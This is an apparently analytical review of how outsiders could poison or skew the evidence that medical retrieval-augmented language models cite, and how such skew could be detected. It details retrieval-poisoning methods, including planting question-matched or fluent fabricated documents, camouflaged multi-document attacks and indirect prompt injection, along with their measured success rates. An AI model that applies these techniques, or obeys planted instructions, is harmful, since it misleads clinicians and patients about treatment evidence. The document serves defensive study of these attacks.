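# Malicious information in medical evidence retrieval: how outsiders could skew what a language model cites, and how to detect and prevent it

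## How a language model selects medical evidence, and where outsiders can interfere

A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting which words come next, based on patterns in a very large body of earlier text. Clinicians and patients now use such models to find medical evidence. They type a question about a treatment, and the system returns a short answer with references to studies. OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, draws its answers from a curated collection of sources. The systematic review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* cites the maker's report that over 40% of US physicians, roughly 400,000 people, consult it daily.

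A common treatment can have dozens of trials, but an answer has room for only a few, and the reader does not see how they were chosen. An outsider, meaning someone who neither builds nor operates the system, might try to change that choice by planting false material or by making true but one-sided material easier to find. How feasible this is depends on the steps between the question and the citation.

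### From question to citation

Most of these systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which first fetches documents on a question and then has a language model answer from them. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) had 18 medical experts check the output of each step for 200 questions, half from real patients and half in the style of the US medical licensing examination. The models tested, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, are old by now, and current models probably select evidence better, so the figures below are more useful for seeing where a pipeline can lose evidence than for estimating how much a current product loses.

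Before the system takes questions, developers assemble a corpus, the collection of documents it can search. They split the documents into passages and convert each passage into a vector, a list of numbers computed so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. Kim and colleagues built their corpus from PubMed (the US government's index of biomedical articles), Wikipedia, clinical guidelines, textbooks and StatPearls, a clinical reference work. The choice of sources affects security because anyone can edit Wikipedia, while an outsider would have to get past a publisher to change a textbook.

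A system can search with text other than the user's question. In one version that Kim and colleagues tested, the model first answers unaided and the system searches with that draft, which usually contains more of the right medical vocabulary than the question. The draft therefore affects which evidence the system retrieves. Combined with a filter for irrelevant passages, this method raised Llama's accuracy on one set of examination questions by 12 percentage points.

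The retriever fetches candidate passages, typically by comparing the query's vector with the vectors of the stored passages and returning the closest. A passage's vector is close to the query's when the two are similar in subject and wording. The calculation does not measure whether a passage is true, or whether it comes from a large randomised trial or a letter to the editor.

Many pipelines add a reranker, which reorders the candidates by estimated relevance, often with a slower model that processes the query and a passage together. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) compared several arrangements on licensing questions with a textbook corpus, and the most effective one combined query rewriting, vector retrieval and a reranker of this type. But a relevant passage can still be weak evidence, and Sun, Zhao and colleagues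 (2025) argue in *META-RAG* that RAG struggles to pick out high-quality medical evidence. They propose a ranking method modelled on meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of trials. Their method weighs how reliable each article is, how far it agrees with the others and whether its result applies to the case at hand.

The top passages form the evidence pool, the passages the system gives the model for one answer. Kim and colleagues gave the model 16 passages per question. The experts judged 22% of these relevant, or about three and a half per question on average, and found no relevant passage for 31% of the questions.

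Finally, the model chooses what to mention as it writes its answer. GPT-4o gave 4.9 references per answer on average. It cited 1.8 of the relevant passages in its pool and 2.6 irrelevant ones. A sound study can therefore be left out because the retriever misses it or because the model doesn't use it after it is retrieved. Likewise, a planted document can affect the answer only if it enters the pool and the model then uses it.

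A correct citation may not show where an answer came from. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025) point out in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* that standard RAG does not cite its sources unless developers add a mechanism for it. Of the 126 approaches in their survey that used external sources, 58% retrieved documents before writing the answer. Another 18% wrote the answer first and then looked for documents that matched it, so the cited documents support the answer but were not used to write it.

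### Answering from memory

A model can also name studies without searching, using what it learned in training. Qi and Pan (2026), in *Epistemic and ethical limits of large language models in evidence-based medicine*, tested this with ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini-2.5 flash. They asked each model five times, in a new conversation each time, for three key trials of PD-1/PD-L1 inhibitors, a class of immunotherapy drugs, in advanced lung cancer.

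The trial KEYNOTE-024 appeared in every run for ChatGPT and Gemini and in three of five for DeepSeek. KEYNOTE-042 appeared in two of ChatGPT's five. A study's inclusion frequency is the share of runs in which it appears, so in ChatGPT's answers these trials had inclusion frequencies of 100% and 40%. Qi and Pan could not explain this pattern, but they warned that uneven selection might raise the risk of someone steering it by injecting malicious content. Their findings are a reason to investigate that risk but don't establish it, because the experiment involved neither an attacker nor retrieval, and a landmark trial may recur because it merits citation.

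### Three kinds of failure

The most familiar failure is citing a paper that does not exist, which happens mainly when a model answers from memory. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) switched retrieval off and asked GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 for ten references on each of ten topics in neurological intensive care. Of the 300 references, 165 (55%) contained some inaccuracy and 85 (28%) matched no publication. The share of fabricated references ranged from 8% for DeepSeek to 50% for Grok.

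Retrieval can almost eliminate fabricated references. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, examined all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence returned to 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. *Trust, truth and transparency*, a comparison of nine AI models on surgical information, found no fabricated references from five of the models, but 34% of Grok 3's references were fabricated. Readers can catch most fabrications by looking up the paper. They need to check the title as well as the link, because three of the 85 fabrications that Seifi and Seyfi found had an identifier that resolved correctly.

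Confirming that a document exists does not show whether its content is true. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) studies health documents deliberately written or altered to mislead while appearing credible. A document placed or altered so that a system will retrieve it and be misled is usually called a poisoned document. The paper divides such an attack into a way in, which is the ranking that lifts the document into the evidence pool, and a payload, which is the document's content.

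The malicious content may be a false claim or a command, such as a hidden line in a web page telling any model that processes the page to recommend a certain product. Planting such a command is called prompt injection, in which text reaches a model as data or as part of a message but acts on it as an instruction. For false content, it is useful to check provenance, the verifiable record of where a document came from and whether anyone has changed or retracted it. Lotan and colleagues found no invented references in OpenEvidence's answers, but they did not test whether the references supported its clinical claims.

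An answer can mislead even when every statement in it is true. Suppose that ten eligible trials of a drug exist, all of similar size and quality, and that the drug helped in five and did not help in the other five. If an answer cites only the five favourable trials, every reference is genuine and every sentence may be accurate, but the reader will wrongly think that the trials agree. Checking each sentence will not expose the error, because the problem is that the five unfavourable trials were left out.

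Detecting selection skew requires a reference set, which is a list of the eligible studies on a question compiled independently of the model. One source is a systematic review, which searches for and appraises all the trials on a question under a fixed protocol. Selection skew is a systematic difference between the studies a model presents and the selection the reference set would justify. One lopsided answer can be due to chance, so only repeated runs can show that the difference is systematic. A preference for larger or better trials is justified and doesn't count as skew. The ten trials in the example are alike in size and quality so that neither can justify favoring some over others.

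A language model can skew the evidence it cites without any outside interference. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how models choose citations, separately from how papers are retrieved. Eleven models were shown random panels of 30 papers from a pool of 120 real ones and could cite at most ten. They saw real titles and abstracts but false author names, shuffled dates and no citation counts, so fame could not affect the choice. The twelve most-cited papers received between 23% and 30% of all citations, compared with 15.6% if the models had chosen without preference, and models from different companies favoured much the same papers. Eight human experts who did part of the same task showed no comparable shared preference, though one of them completed most of the human task. The papers were about a machine-learning technique, so the detailed results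 may not carry over to clinical trials, but they do show that models can narrow the evidence even when retrieval is fair. For GPT-5 mini, about 90% of the variation in preference came from the papers' content, which suggests that an author would gain little by only rewording an abstract.

Part of the skew lies in the literature. Journals publish positive results more readily than null ones, and Sun and Guo (2026), in *When More Evidence Hurts*, worked out what this does to a system that keeps searching. Let each retrieved paper report a benefit with probability ½ + *b*, where *b* is the publication bias, even though the treatment does nothing. Let the system declare a benefit whenever more than half of its papers are positive. After *t* papers the chance of a wrong verdict is approximately

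Φ(*b*√*t* / σ), with σ² = (½ + *b*)(½ − *b*),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This rises towards certainty as *t* grows. For *b* = 0.1, the simulated error rate climbed from 61% to 81% by the twentieth paper. Further reading makes the system surer of the wrong answer.

The effect was milder with real retrieval. Sun and Guo tested their system on 140 questions from Cochrane reviews, a widely used body of systematic reviews. The share of questions on which the system had the right answer and then lost it rose from 7.9% with three retrieval steps to 15.7% with twenty. In the example of the ten trials, if two of the unfavourable ones were never published in a journal, even an even-handed search would find five favourable trials and three unfavourable ones.

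Language models may also favour papers that are free to read. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that between 77% and 92% of the verified citations from ten models pointed to open-access papers, which make up about 50% to 55% of the literature. If medical retrieval has the same bias, a sponsor could make favourable trials more visible by paying for open access. Doing so is common and often praiseworthy, so it can be hard to tell promotion from manipulation.

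All three failures matter more if readers take a citation as a reason to stop checking. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found that physicians were more likely to defer to an answer when they judged that a citation supported it. The evidence is observational, and part of the analysis uses only 48 decisions. Still, in the example of the ten trials, each citation does support the sentence it follows, so a physician who checked them all would have more reason to defer.

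### What an outsider can reach

According to *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 135 works on the security of these systems, the central problem is that an attacker does not need to touch the model or the prompt that the user sees. For medical evidence, attackers have four main points of entry, which require very different kinds of access.

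**Training text.** Anyone who can publish text where a developer will collect it can try to influence what a model later says from memory. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Alber and colleagues in which medical misinformation in 0.001% of the training tokens (words or pieces of words) made a model more likely to generate harmful medical text. In a training set of a trillion tokens, that share would be ten million tokens. The attacker has to wait for the next round of training and cannot be sure that the material will pass the developer's filters. A more direct method is to alter the parameters of a freely downloadable model and republish it for a hospital to pick up. Developers can reduce outsiders' influence on training by restricting the sources they use. According to the product review *OpenEvidence*,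 the company's founder says it has used only US government material and licensed sources such as the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

An attacker can add a document to the shared corpus that the system searches. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) treats insert-only access as the realistic case, meaning that the attacker can add documents but can't read or delete the others. When the corpus draws on a public site such as Wikipedia, an account there may be enough. To reach a hospital's internal library, the attacker would need upload rights or a document that staff will import themselves. A black-box attacker can only query the retriever and see what it returns, while a white-box attacker has the model's parameters. An attacker between these two can tune a document against a substitute retriever and hope that it also works on the real one. Researchers have concentrated on this entry point,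 and 42 of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues counted involve poisoning the stored knowledge before retrieval.

**The open web.** Outsiders can interfere even more easily with systems that search live pages, because they only need to publish a page and get it to rank. The page can carry a prompt injection, which Goh and colleagues call indirect because the instruction arrives through a source the model consults rather than through the user's message. The web is also an obvious place to spread information that is true but one-sided. Someone who wanted the five favourable trials to dominate could publish summaries, commentaries and press releases about only those five, and a filter that looks for false statements would not detect the bias.

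**Software between user and model.** A question usually passes through a browser, an application and perhaps some plug-ins before it reaches the model, and any of these can change it. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated code that added hidden text to patients' messages, including fabricated meta-analyses and guideline excerpts in some scenarios. The attacker's intended output appeared in 102 of 108 dialogues (the attack success rate), while the same sort of unsafe advice appeared in four of 108 untampered dialogues. Text added this way bypasses the retriever and the reranker, so it doesn't have to outrank other sources. But this access is hard to get, because it requires malicious code in the victim's browser or a compromised supplier. Lee and colleagues measured what happens once an attacker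 has this access, not how easily an attacker could get it.

### Why medicine differs

Medical questions are often less settled than those in many tests of these systems, where each question has one right answer that a poisoned document has to contradict. Reviewers grade how much confidence a body of evidence deserves, commonly with a scheme called GRADE that runs from high to very low. *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews* compiled 13,440 such gradings from Cochrane reviews, of which 14% were high and 54% were low or very low. Where the evidence is weak or divided, a slanted answer contradicts no established fact, and a physician who doubts it has no single authoritative result to check it against.

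Kim and colleagues also note that guidelines and drug information change often, and they cite an evaluation in which six leading models did poorly on questions about newly approved drugs. Because last year's guideline may now be wrong, developers have to keep adding new documents to a medical corpus, even one that began as a trusted collection, and an outsider's document can be among them.

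## Three views of how serious the danger is

People who study or build these systems disagree about how much harm a planted document would do. Some security researchers think outsiders can already steer medical answers. Developers tend to reply that good sources and newer models keep the danger small. Other writers, including scholars of misinformation and internet law, worry more about marketing, citation habits and undisclosed ranking rules, which can distort the evidence without an attacker. Few authors hold only one of these views, and a single paper often contains arguments for two of them.

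### Outsiders can already steer the answers

Lee and colleagues added hidden text to patients' messages and got unsafe advice back in most dialogues. They describe an "imminent threat that current safeguards cannot address". They write that a model cannot reliably tell a real source from an invented one presented as a properly formatted abstract. A system designed to rely on evidence will also rely on a good imitation of it, and they doubt that technical measures alone can correct this.

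Mahmud Omar of Harvard Medical School similarly said that models are more likely to elaborate on false information when it looks like formal medical writing, according to Qazinform's *Scientists invent fake illness and AI spreads it as real*. He was speaking after a Swedish researcher, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, invented a disease and several chatbots described it as real. She had written about the disease in preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. In Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, she calls preprints academia's tabloids, "because anything can end up there", and says she had not expected them to carry so much weight.

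DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) write in *Opportunities and Risks of Generative AI through the Health Information Journey* that sellers of unproven remedies, and states that want to weaken another country's health, could flood the internet with such material at minimal cost. The change from lists of links to single answers may increase the reward for manipulating them. Harpreet Chatha, who runs a search consultancy, warns in eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* that someone could follow manipulated medical advice and end up sicker.

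A model's existing medical knowledge gives it some protection against planted falsehoods. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that models often correct crude errors or refuse to repeat them. But a diagnosis often allows more than one plausible reading, and a document that favours the wrong one does not clearly conflict with the model's medical knowledge. Lee and colleagues describe the same weakness in treatment advice. Some weak evidence supports red ginseng, and opioids for moderate pain, so a recommendation for either may not trigger a model's safety rules and looks much like its normal advice.

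Yang and colleagues also criticise most published attacks for unrealistically assuming that the attacker knows in advance what users will ask. These attacks become much less effective when that assumption fails. They say their own attack needs only limited knowledge of what the database contains. However, it targets systems that retrieve medical images paired with reports, and it alters the images to get its material retrieved, so it doesn't show that an attacker could do the same in a text search for clinical trials.

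Lee and colleagues write that prompt injection requires no privileged access. That is true of an instruction on a public web page, but the browser attack they simulated does require it. They acknowledge that they used simulated dialogues and a small selection of models, without clinician oversight. They still conclude that it is too early to offer these models to patients, who may be unable to recognise fabricated evidence. They want regulators to require adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately attack a system before its release. They say US and European rules concentrate on bias and normal operating conditions.

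### Good sources and newer models can contain the danger

One view is that the danger can be contained, partly because a planted document usually has to compete with genuine ones in the evidence pool. Amirshahi and colleagues found that misleading health documents did substantial damage, but that models could still answer correctly when the pool also contained helpful documents. They add that many published attacks are clumsy. Some attackers paste the expected question into the planted document so that it ranks well, and a person or an automatic filter can easily spot the repetition. Yang and colleagues concede that, with medical images, an attacker who doesn't know the question can seldom displace the genuine evidence with a few planted items, and that planting enough to be sure of success makes the attack conspicuous.

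This protection depends on the retriever finding sound evidence. Amirshahi and colleagues gave the documents directly to the models, so they tested the effect of having sound evidence present but not how often a retriever would find it. In the older pipeline that Kim and colleagues examined, the pool often held nothing relevant, so a planted document would have had little competition.

Makers of clinical tools put more weight on choosing the sources. Travis Zack, the chief medical officer of OpenEvidence, says that general models might take their information from the *New England Journal of Medicine* or from Reddit forums. In Healthcare Brew's *OpenEvidence offers ‘ChatGPT for doctors’ and learns only from verified medical journals* (2025), he says that OpenEvidence takes information only from trusted sources and gives clinicians access to the papers to check the answers. Jack Lindeman, a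 senior vice president at the company, describes a search system that finds the relevant guidelines, papers and reviews, with "a layer of conversational fluency on top". An undated OpenEvidence announcement adds that the company ranks its sources "in real time according to evidence and quality".

If these descriptions are accurate, an attacker would have to get past a journal, a guideline body or a government agency. But these institutions make mistakes. The journal *Cureus* published, and later retracted, a study that cited the invented disease as real. Lindeman also says OpenEvidence adds new material as soon as it is published, which keeps answers current but leaves little time for other researchers to find a paper's faults.

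A vetted collection doesn't guarantee better answers, either. AusDoc's *'Irredeemable flaws'* describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which general models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic outperformed OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, another tool that uses only clinical sources. OpenEvidence accused the researchers of bias and "irredeemable" methodological errors. Even if the study is right, it bears only indirectly on security, because a tool that is less accurate on ordinary questions can still be harder to poison.

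OpenAI and Google defended themselves over the invented disease by pointing to newer models. Supercar Blondie's *AI was told about a fake disease and it didn't take long* quotes OpenAI as saying that the models behind ChatGPT are now "significantly better at providing safe, accurate medical information". Google said that the earlier answers came from older models. It also said that it was open about the limitations of generative AI and that Gemini advises users to consult professionals, though this advice leaves the user to catch the error.

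Some evidence supports the companies' claim. By spring 2026 chatbots seemed to recognise the hoax, according to Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed*, although ChatGPT and Perplexity had given conflicting accounts of the disease only a month earlier. But the hoax was famous by then, and a model that can find news stories exposing a fake disease can reject it without detecting the fake on its own. No such stories exist for a fake that nobody has exposed.

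Developers could instead train or instruct models to be more suspicious of sources. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that safety training may help, since the models they tested resisted false claims about COVID-19 better than other health misinformation. But suspicion is useful only if it falls on the right sources. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports that telling models to check a source's statistics made some of them less trusting of both impossible and valid figures.

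### Ordinary skew matters more than attack

DeVerna and colleagues open with a case that involved no attacker. After a diagnosis of gallstones, one of the four authors searched Google for a suitable diet. The AI-generated summary described a diet that would supposedly get rid of gallstones and cited a Mayo Clinic article, but the article called the remedy ineffective and risky.

DeVerna and colleagues also argue that a system able to consult many sources will not necessarily put reliable medical evidence first, and that a smooth synthesis can hide disagreements and gaps. The resulting harms build up quietly across many systems, which makes them hard to trace to a cause or to regulate. They also think that current incentives favour commercial goals over public health. They list the poisoning of training data among the risks, but most of the failures they describe can happen without an attack.

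Marketing is one source of such distortion. Companies have begun to design web content so that AI systems will use it in their answers, a practice called generative engine optimisation. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks*, warn that it can place undisclosed commercial influence inside the evidence itself and concentrate influence in ways that are hard to contest. Readers can recognise an advertisement beside search results more easily than a sales page that a chatbot has paraphrased. In medicine, Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) reports that chatbots send users to potentially misleading pages from private providers.

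Models' citations can also be skewed without any marketer's influence. *Citing Less Critically* (2026), a study of computational linguistics papers, found that model-generated citations favour older and highly cited work and less often contrast with earlier findings. If models do the same with clinical trials, a trial that contradicts a famous one would be less likely to appear. But the direction of the skew can differ between systems. The AI search tools tested in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) found recent articles more often than older ones, and reached some publishers' articles far more easily than others'. That test concerned a weather pattern, but unequal access to publishers could affect a medical search too.

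These errors are hard to notice in a single answer. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) describes how AI systems that propose research could carry publication bias forward. Each output would be "locally defensible" given what the system retrieved, but the literature as a whole would become more misleading, and only an audit across many outputs would expose the pattern. One AI system may also cite another's claim as earlier evidence, and the claim may later look like a confirmed result.

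Curated collections can have the same problem. In *OpenEvidence at ISMPP Annual*, Nobes, Sanders and colleagues ask how clinicians can know that OpenEvidence's summaries represent all the evidence when it lacks access to every medical journal, and whether its ranking of evidence undervalues studies of routine care. They wrote for Open Pharma, which promotes the communication of research sponsored by drug companies, so they have an interest in which papers such tools display. Their question about access is still fair, because a licensing agreement may exclude sound papers along with false ones, and a reader of the answer would not know which were missing.

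The most forceful statement of this position, *Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026), comes from outside medicine. It argues that routine product decisions about which sources to retrieve, maintain or buy are reshaping public knowledge, with no malicious actor involved. Its main example is Reddit, whose share of citations in ChatGPT's search answers fell from 3.83% to about 0.5% within days in August 2026. OpenAI did not publicly explain the drop. The paper concludes that nobody outside the companies can meaningfully inspect or contest such changes.

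Their own example suggests a narrower conclusion. Promptwatch, an outside analytics company, detected and measured the fall, but outsiders did not know the cause. They also had no standard for how often ChatGPT ought to cite Reddit. Medicine has an advantage here because systematic reviews can supply a reference set.

None of these authors compares the harm from ordinary skew with the harm from attacks, so the claim that skew matters more is a judgement. The two can also overlap. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) ask whether AI search engines can avoid citing AI-generated pages, and warn that users may be harmed if they cannot. A careless publisher or someone who means to deceive might produce such a page, and the search engine would face the same difficulty either way.

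### Where the views part

Some of the disagreement is about words. Suppose that a clinic designs its pages so that chatbots cite the five favourable trials from the earlier example and none of the others. A security researcher might call this an attack, while the clinic would call it marketing, and the patient gets the same one-sided answer. Other disagreements are about facts:

1. Can planted material reach the evidence pool? The answer may depend on whether the attacker can predict the question, and on whether the system searches the open web or a vetted collection.
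2. Has anyone steered medical answers in public, and for gain? The invented disease was a researcher's demonstration, which leaves open how often people with something to sell attempt the same thing.
3. Does a model follow bad evidence when good evidence is beside it? The hope of containment rests heavily on the answer, and a model that rejects a crude falsehood may still accept a plausible one.
4. Can repeated questioning reveal skew from the outside? If it can, Klonick and DiResta are too pessimistic about measurement, at least in medicine, though a measured skew would not by itself identify who or what caused it.
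5. Can the operators of clinical collections keep poisoned sources out, and remove those they have already let in?
6. Can checks on the evidence pool or on the finished answer catch what gets through, including a one-sided choice of genuine trials?

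## Can planted material reach the evidence a model reads?

To change an answer, a planted document must reach the evidence the model reads and then lead the model to the answer the attacker wants. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) calls these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. It describes an earlier attack that used strings of random characters, which ranked well for many questions but failed the generation condition because they made no claim that could steer the model to a chosen answer. A convincing false trial report fails the retrieval condition if it ranks fiftieth and the system passes on only the top five passages.

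### How similarity search can be exploited

Retrievers often score how close a passage's vector, *f*(*d*), is to the question's vector, *f*(*q*), using the inner product *f*(*q*)·*f*(*d*), which multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. An attacker who can guess the question therefore needs text that scores higher than the genuine evidence.

This can be surprisingly easy, because text that repeats the question's wording lands very close and genuine evidence often does not. Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, measured both effects. When they joined an unrelated text *t* to a question *q*, the vector moved mostly at right angles to the question's own vector:

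*f*(*q* + *t*) ≈ *f*(*q*) + *v*, with *f*(*q*)·*v* ≈ 0.

The combined passage then scores about as well as the question would score against itself. With Contriever, a general-purpose retriever, the five best genuine textbook passages averaged only roughly 15% to 28% of that score, depending on the set of questions. With MedCPT, a retriever trained on biomedical searches, they averaged about 45% to 70%. Specialised training narrowed the gap, but a planted passage could still outrank the real ones.

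Zou and colleagues had already shown that an attacker might need only a few documents. For each of a set of general-knowledge questions with short factual answers, they added five planted texts to a collection of about 2.68 million genuine ones. The model gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time, so the planted texts must have entered the evidence pool at least about that often.

Zou and colleagues assumed an attacker who could not read the collection or query the retriever or the model, but who knew the exact questions and could add texts. Adding texts is plausible for a system built on Wikipedia, since they cite an estimate that someone could maliciously edit 6.5% of its documents. Knowing the exact question is less plausible, because two clinicians with the same problem will rarely type the same sentence.

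### Tests on medical text

Xian and colleagues tested whether retrievers would pick up text planted in medical collections. They tried every combination of three collections, three retrievers, five sets of questions and five kinds of planted text, 225 in all. The collections were textbooks (about 126,000 passages), StatPearls (about 301,000) and a random sample of about two million PubMed abstracts. They counted an attack as successful if the planted text ranked first or second for its question.

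Success rates ranged from 58% to 100%. Most of the planted text had nothing to do with the question. One passage gave a fictional student's contact details and another described a Dutch national holiday, yet both ranked above genuine medical passages. The experiment tested only retrieval, so it doesn't show what a model would have done with the planted passages.

Success rates varied between retrievers, especially on short questions, although Xian and colleagues conclude that all the retrievers were similarly vulnerable. Long questions were the easiest to exploit. For examination questions that describe a patient in detail, averaging 177 tokens, the planted text reached the top two results at least 95% of the time with every retriever. A long question makes up most of the planted document, so the added text hardly shifts the document's vector. Questions in two other sets averaged 17 and 26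 tokens, which is probably closer to what a busy clinician types. For these, the planted text succeeded 58% to 68% of the time with Contriever and 63% to 99% with the other two retrievers.

The attacker in these tests could add entries to the collection, query the retriever and see both the documents and the vectors it returned. The attack did not need the vectors, which a commercial product would not normally reveal, but it did need the question or something close to it. To test how closely the wording had to match, Xian and colleagues had GPT-4 reword the questions after they had written the planted documents. They describe the resulting drop in the attack's success rate as slight. It was slight in most of the set-ups they retested, but in one the rate fell from 81% to 52%.

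In a further test, the attack succeeded on about 92% of 100 questions that GPT-4 invented as examples of what doctors might commonly ask. The method therefore works on plausible questions, but the test did not measure how often a real doctor's question would be close enough to one that an attacker had prepared for.

Anyone can search PubMed, but an abstract normally gets in through a journal. This weakens Xian and colleagues' argument that an attacker could add material because PubMed is publicly accessible. Their result therefore describes what happens after a fake abstract has been published and indexed, or after someone has planted a document in a private copy of the collection.

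### Crude and fluent text

Planted text that repeats the question is easy to spot, so it matters whether ordinary-looking prose ranks just as high. *CiteShade* (Guo, 2026) compares the two directly. The paper is mainly about getting a model to credit a false answer to a trustworthy source, and its main experiments put the planted document straight into the evidence pool. Guo separately checked whether a retriever would have fetched it.

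The crude version was a single formulaic sentence stating the false answer. The fluent version was a short encyclopaedia-style article, written by a language model and filled with invented details. Guo added each to a collection of about 500 documents and recorded how often it reached the top places:

| Planted text | Ranked first | In the top three | In the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 0% | 5% | 26% |
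| One sentence plus the question | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| Fluent article | 44% | 95% | 97% |
| Fluent article plus the question | 47% | 93% | 98% |

Repeating the question helped the crude sentence somewhat but made almost no difference to the fluent article, which already resembled the question because it discussed the same people and events. An attacker who writes well can therefore leave out the repeated question, which is the most conspicuous sign of manipulation, and lose almost nothing in rank, at least in a collection this small.

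The 39% for a sentence with the question attached is well below what Xian and colleagues found with a similar method. The reason is uncertain because the retrievers and questions differed, but one likely factor is how closely the genuine passages matched the questions. Guo built the collection from passages that came with the test questions, and the genuine evidence typically ranked first. The textbook passages in the medical study matched the examination questions much less closely, so planted text could outrank them more easily.

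Guo's attacker controls one document and can't change or remove any other, which is realistic for someone who maintains a web page or contributes to a shared library. The attacker also tests about three drafts per question on the target system, placing each directly among the model's sources, and keeps one that produces the false answer. An outsider can't insert drafts this way into someone else's product, but could test them on their own copy of a freely available model.

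The questions were about films, musicians and similar subjects, so the rates may not carry over to medicine. But the comparison suggests that true but one-sided material could also rank well. In the earlier example of ten equally good trials, a well-written summary of the five favourable ones would be fluent and closely related to the question, so ranking by similarity would not necessarily place it below a balanced review. None of these experiments tested how well such text ranks.

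### Whether the rates hold in larger collections

A collection of 500 documents is tiny compared with PubMed, which Xian and colleagues put at 23.9 million abstracts. A planted document reaches the top five only if fewer than five others score higher, and a larger collection is likely to contain more documents that do. If one genuine document in every 100,000 would outscore a given planted one, a collection of 500 would almost certainly contain none, and the planted document would rank first. A collection of 2.7 million would contain about 27, so the planted document would miss the top five.

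This calculation assumes that a larger collection has more documents on the same topics, which is usually wrong. Adding a million abstracts about crop diseases would not displace a false paper about migraine. Displacement depends on how many genuine documents closely address the same question. Guo's collection probably held only a handful for each question, so a fluent article on the subject had little competition. The 97% is therefore poor evidence about rates in a full medical index, though it is good evidence that fluent text outperforms crude text.

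The medical study does not settle whether collection size affects success rates either. The rates were about the same for StatPearls and for the PubMed sample, which is about seven times larger, and Xian and colleagues infer that the vulnerability is consistent across collections. But many of the figures for the two collections, including whole rows of results, are identical to two decimal places. That is very unlikely to happen by chance with such different texts, so the comparison is weak evidence that size makes no difference.

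In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) offer better evidence on scale, though again not from medicine. They planted ten documents for each question, a thousand at a time, in three collections of roughly 2.7 million, 5 million and 9 million documents. Each planted document mixed harmless text on the subject with false text and did not repeat the question. The team also changed words so that the ten documents would not look suspiciously similar when the system compared their vectors.

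The success rates here measure how often the model gave the attacker's answer, not how often the retriever fetched a planted document. The most informative ones come from a test in which the system discarded documents that repeated the question. This filter cut the success rates of older attacks to below 12%, but it had little to remove in the newer attack. Across three open-weight models, the newer attack succeeded 75% to 78% of the time on HotpotQA, a collection of five million documents with questions that require combining facts from several of them. The rate was about 40% on the smallest collection, which is paired with the questions Zou and colleagues used, and 26% to 28% on MS MARCO, the largest, which is made up of web passages.

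Collection size alone cannot explain this pattern, because the mid-sized collection was the most vulnerable. Another comparison suggests that retrieval was the main obstacle in the other two. Jung and colleagues made a second version of the planted documents that began with the question. In a test with a different filter, adding the question raised the attack's success rate with the model Qwen3-8B from 27% to 67% on MS MARCO, but only from 71% to 72% on HotpotQA. The false content was the same in both versions, so the most likely explanation is that many of the documents without the question never reached the evidence pool on MS MARCO.

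Adding a reranker did not reliably keep the planted documents out. With the same model, the attack's success rate fell from 77% to 58% on HotpotQA but rose from 26% to 33% on MS MARCO. A reranker scores documents by relevance, so a false document about the right subject can still rank highly.

The attackers in this experiment knew the questions but could not see the target's model or retriever, so they tuned their documents on a substitute retriever. The tuning transferred better to some retrievers than to others. On HotpotQA, the success rate with one model was 75% against the standard retriever, 61% against a newer one and 48% against a commercial retriever from OpenAI.

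The difficulty of planting ten documents per question depends on where the attacker has to put them. The open web requires only ten pages, but a collection of journal abstracts requires ten published articles, and the altered wording would make those hard to get accepted. An example in the paper is close to nonsense even though it comes from the more readable version. An automated collector might accept such text, but an editor would be unlikely to.

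Attacks can therefore have high success rates even in collections of millions of documents, but the rates vary greatly with the question, the retriever and the wording of the planted text. None of these experiments measured success rates across all of PubMed. If success depends on competition from genuine documents, a false paper should be less likely to rank highly for a heavily studied question, such as whether statins prevent heart attacks, than for one about a rare disease or a newly approved drug with only a few papers.

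These results also apply only to systems that search a fixed collection by similarity. Web search engines use other signals, including links and site reputation, so an attacker targeting a system that searches live pages faces a different ranking problem.

### Crowded collections: the case of chest X-rays

Yang and colleagues attacked a system in which a clinician submits an X-ray, the system finds similar ones, and a model uses their accompanying reports to interpret the new X-ray. If the attacker hasn't seen that X-ray, a few planted items will seldom be among the closest matches. All chest X-rays show the same anatomy in nearly the same position, so their vectors are tightly clustered and any new X-ray has many genuine neighbours.

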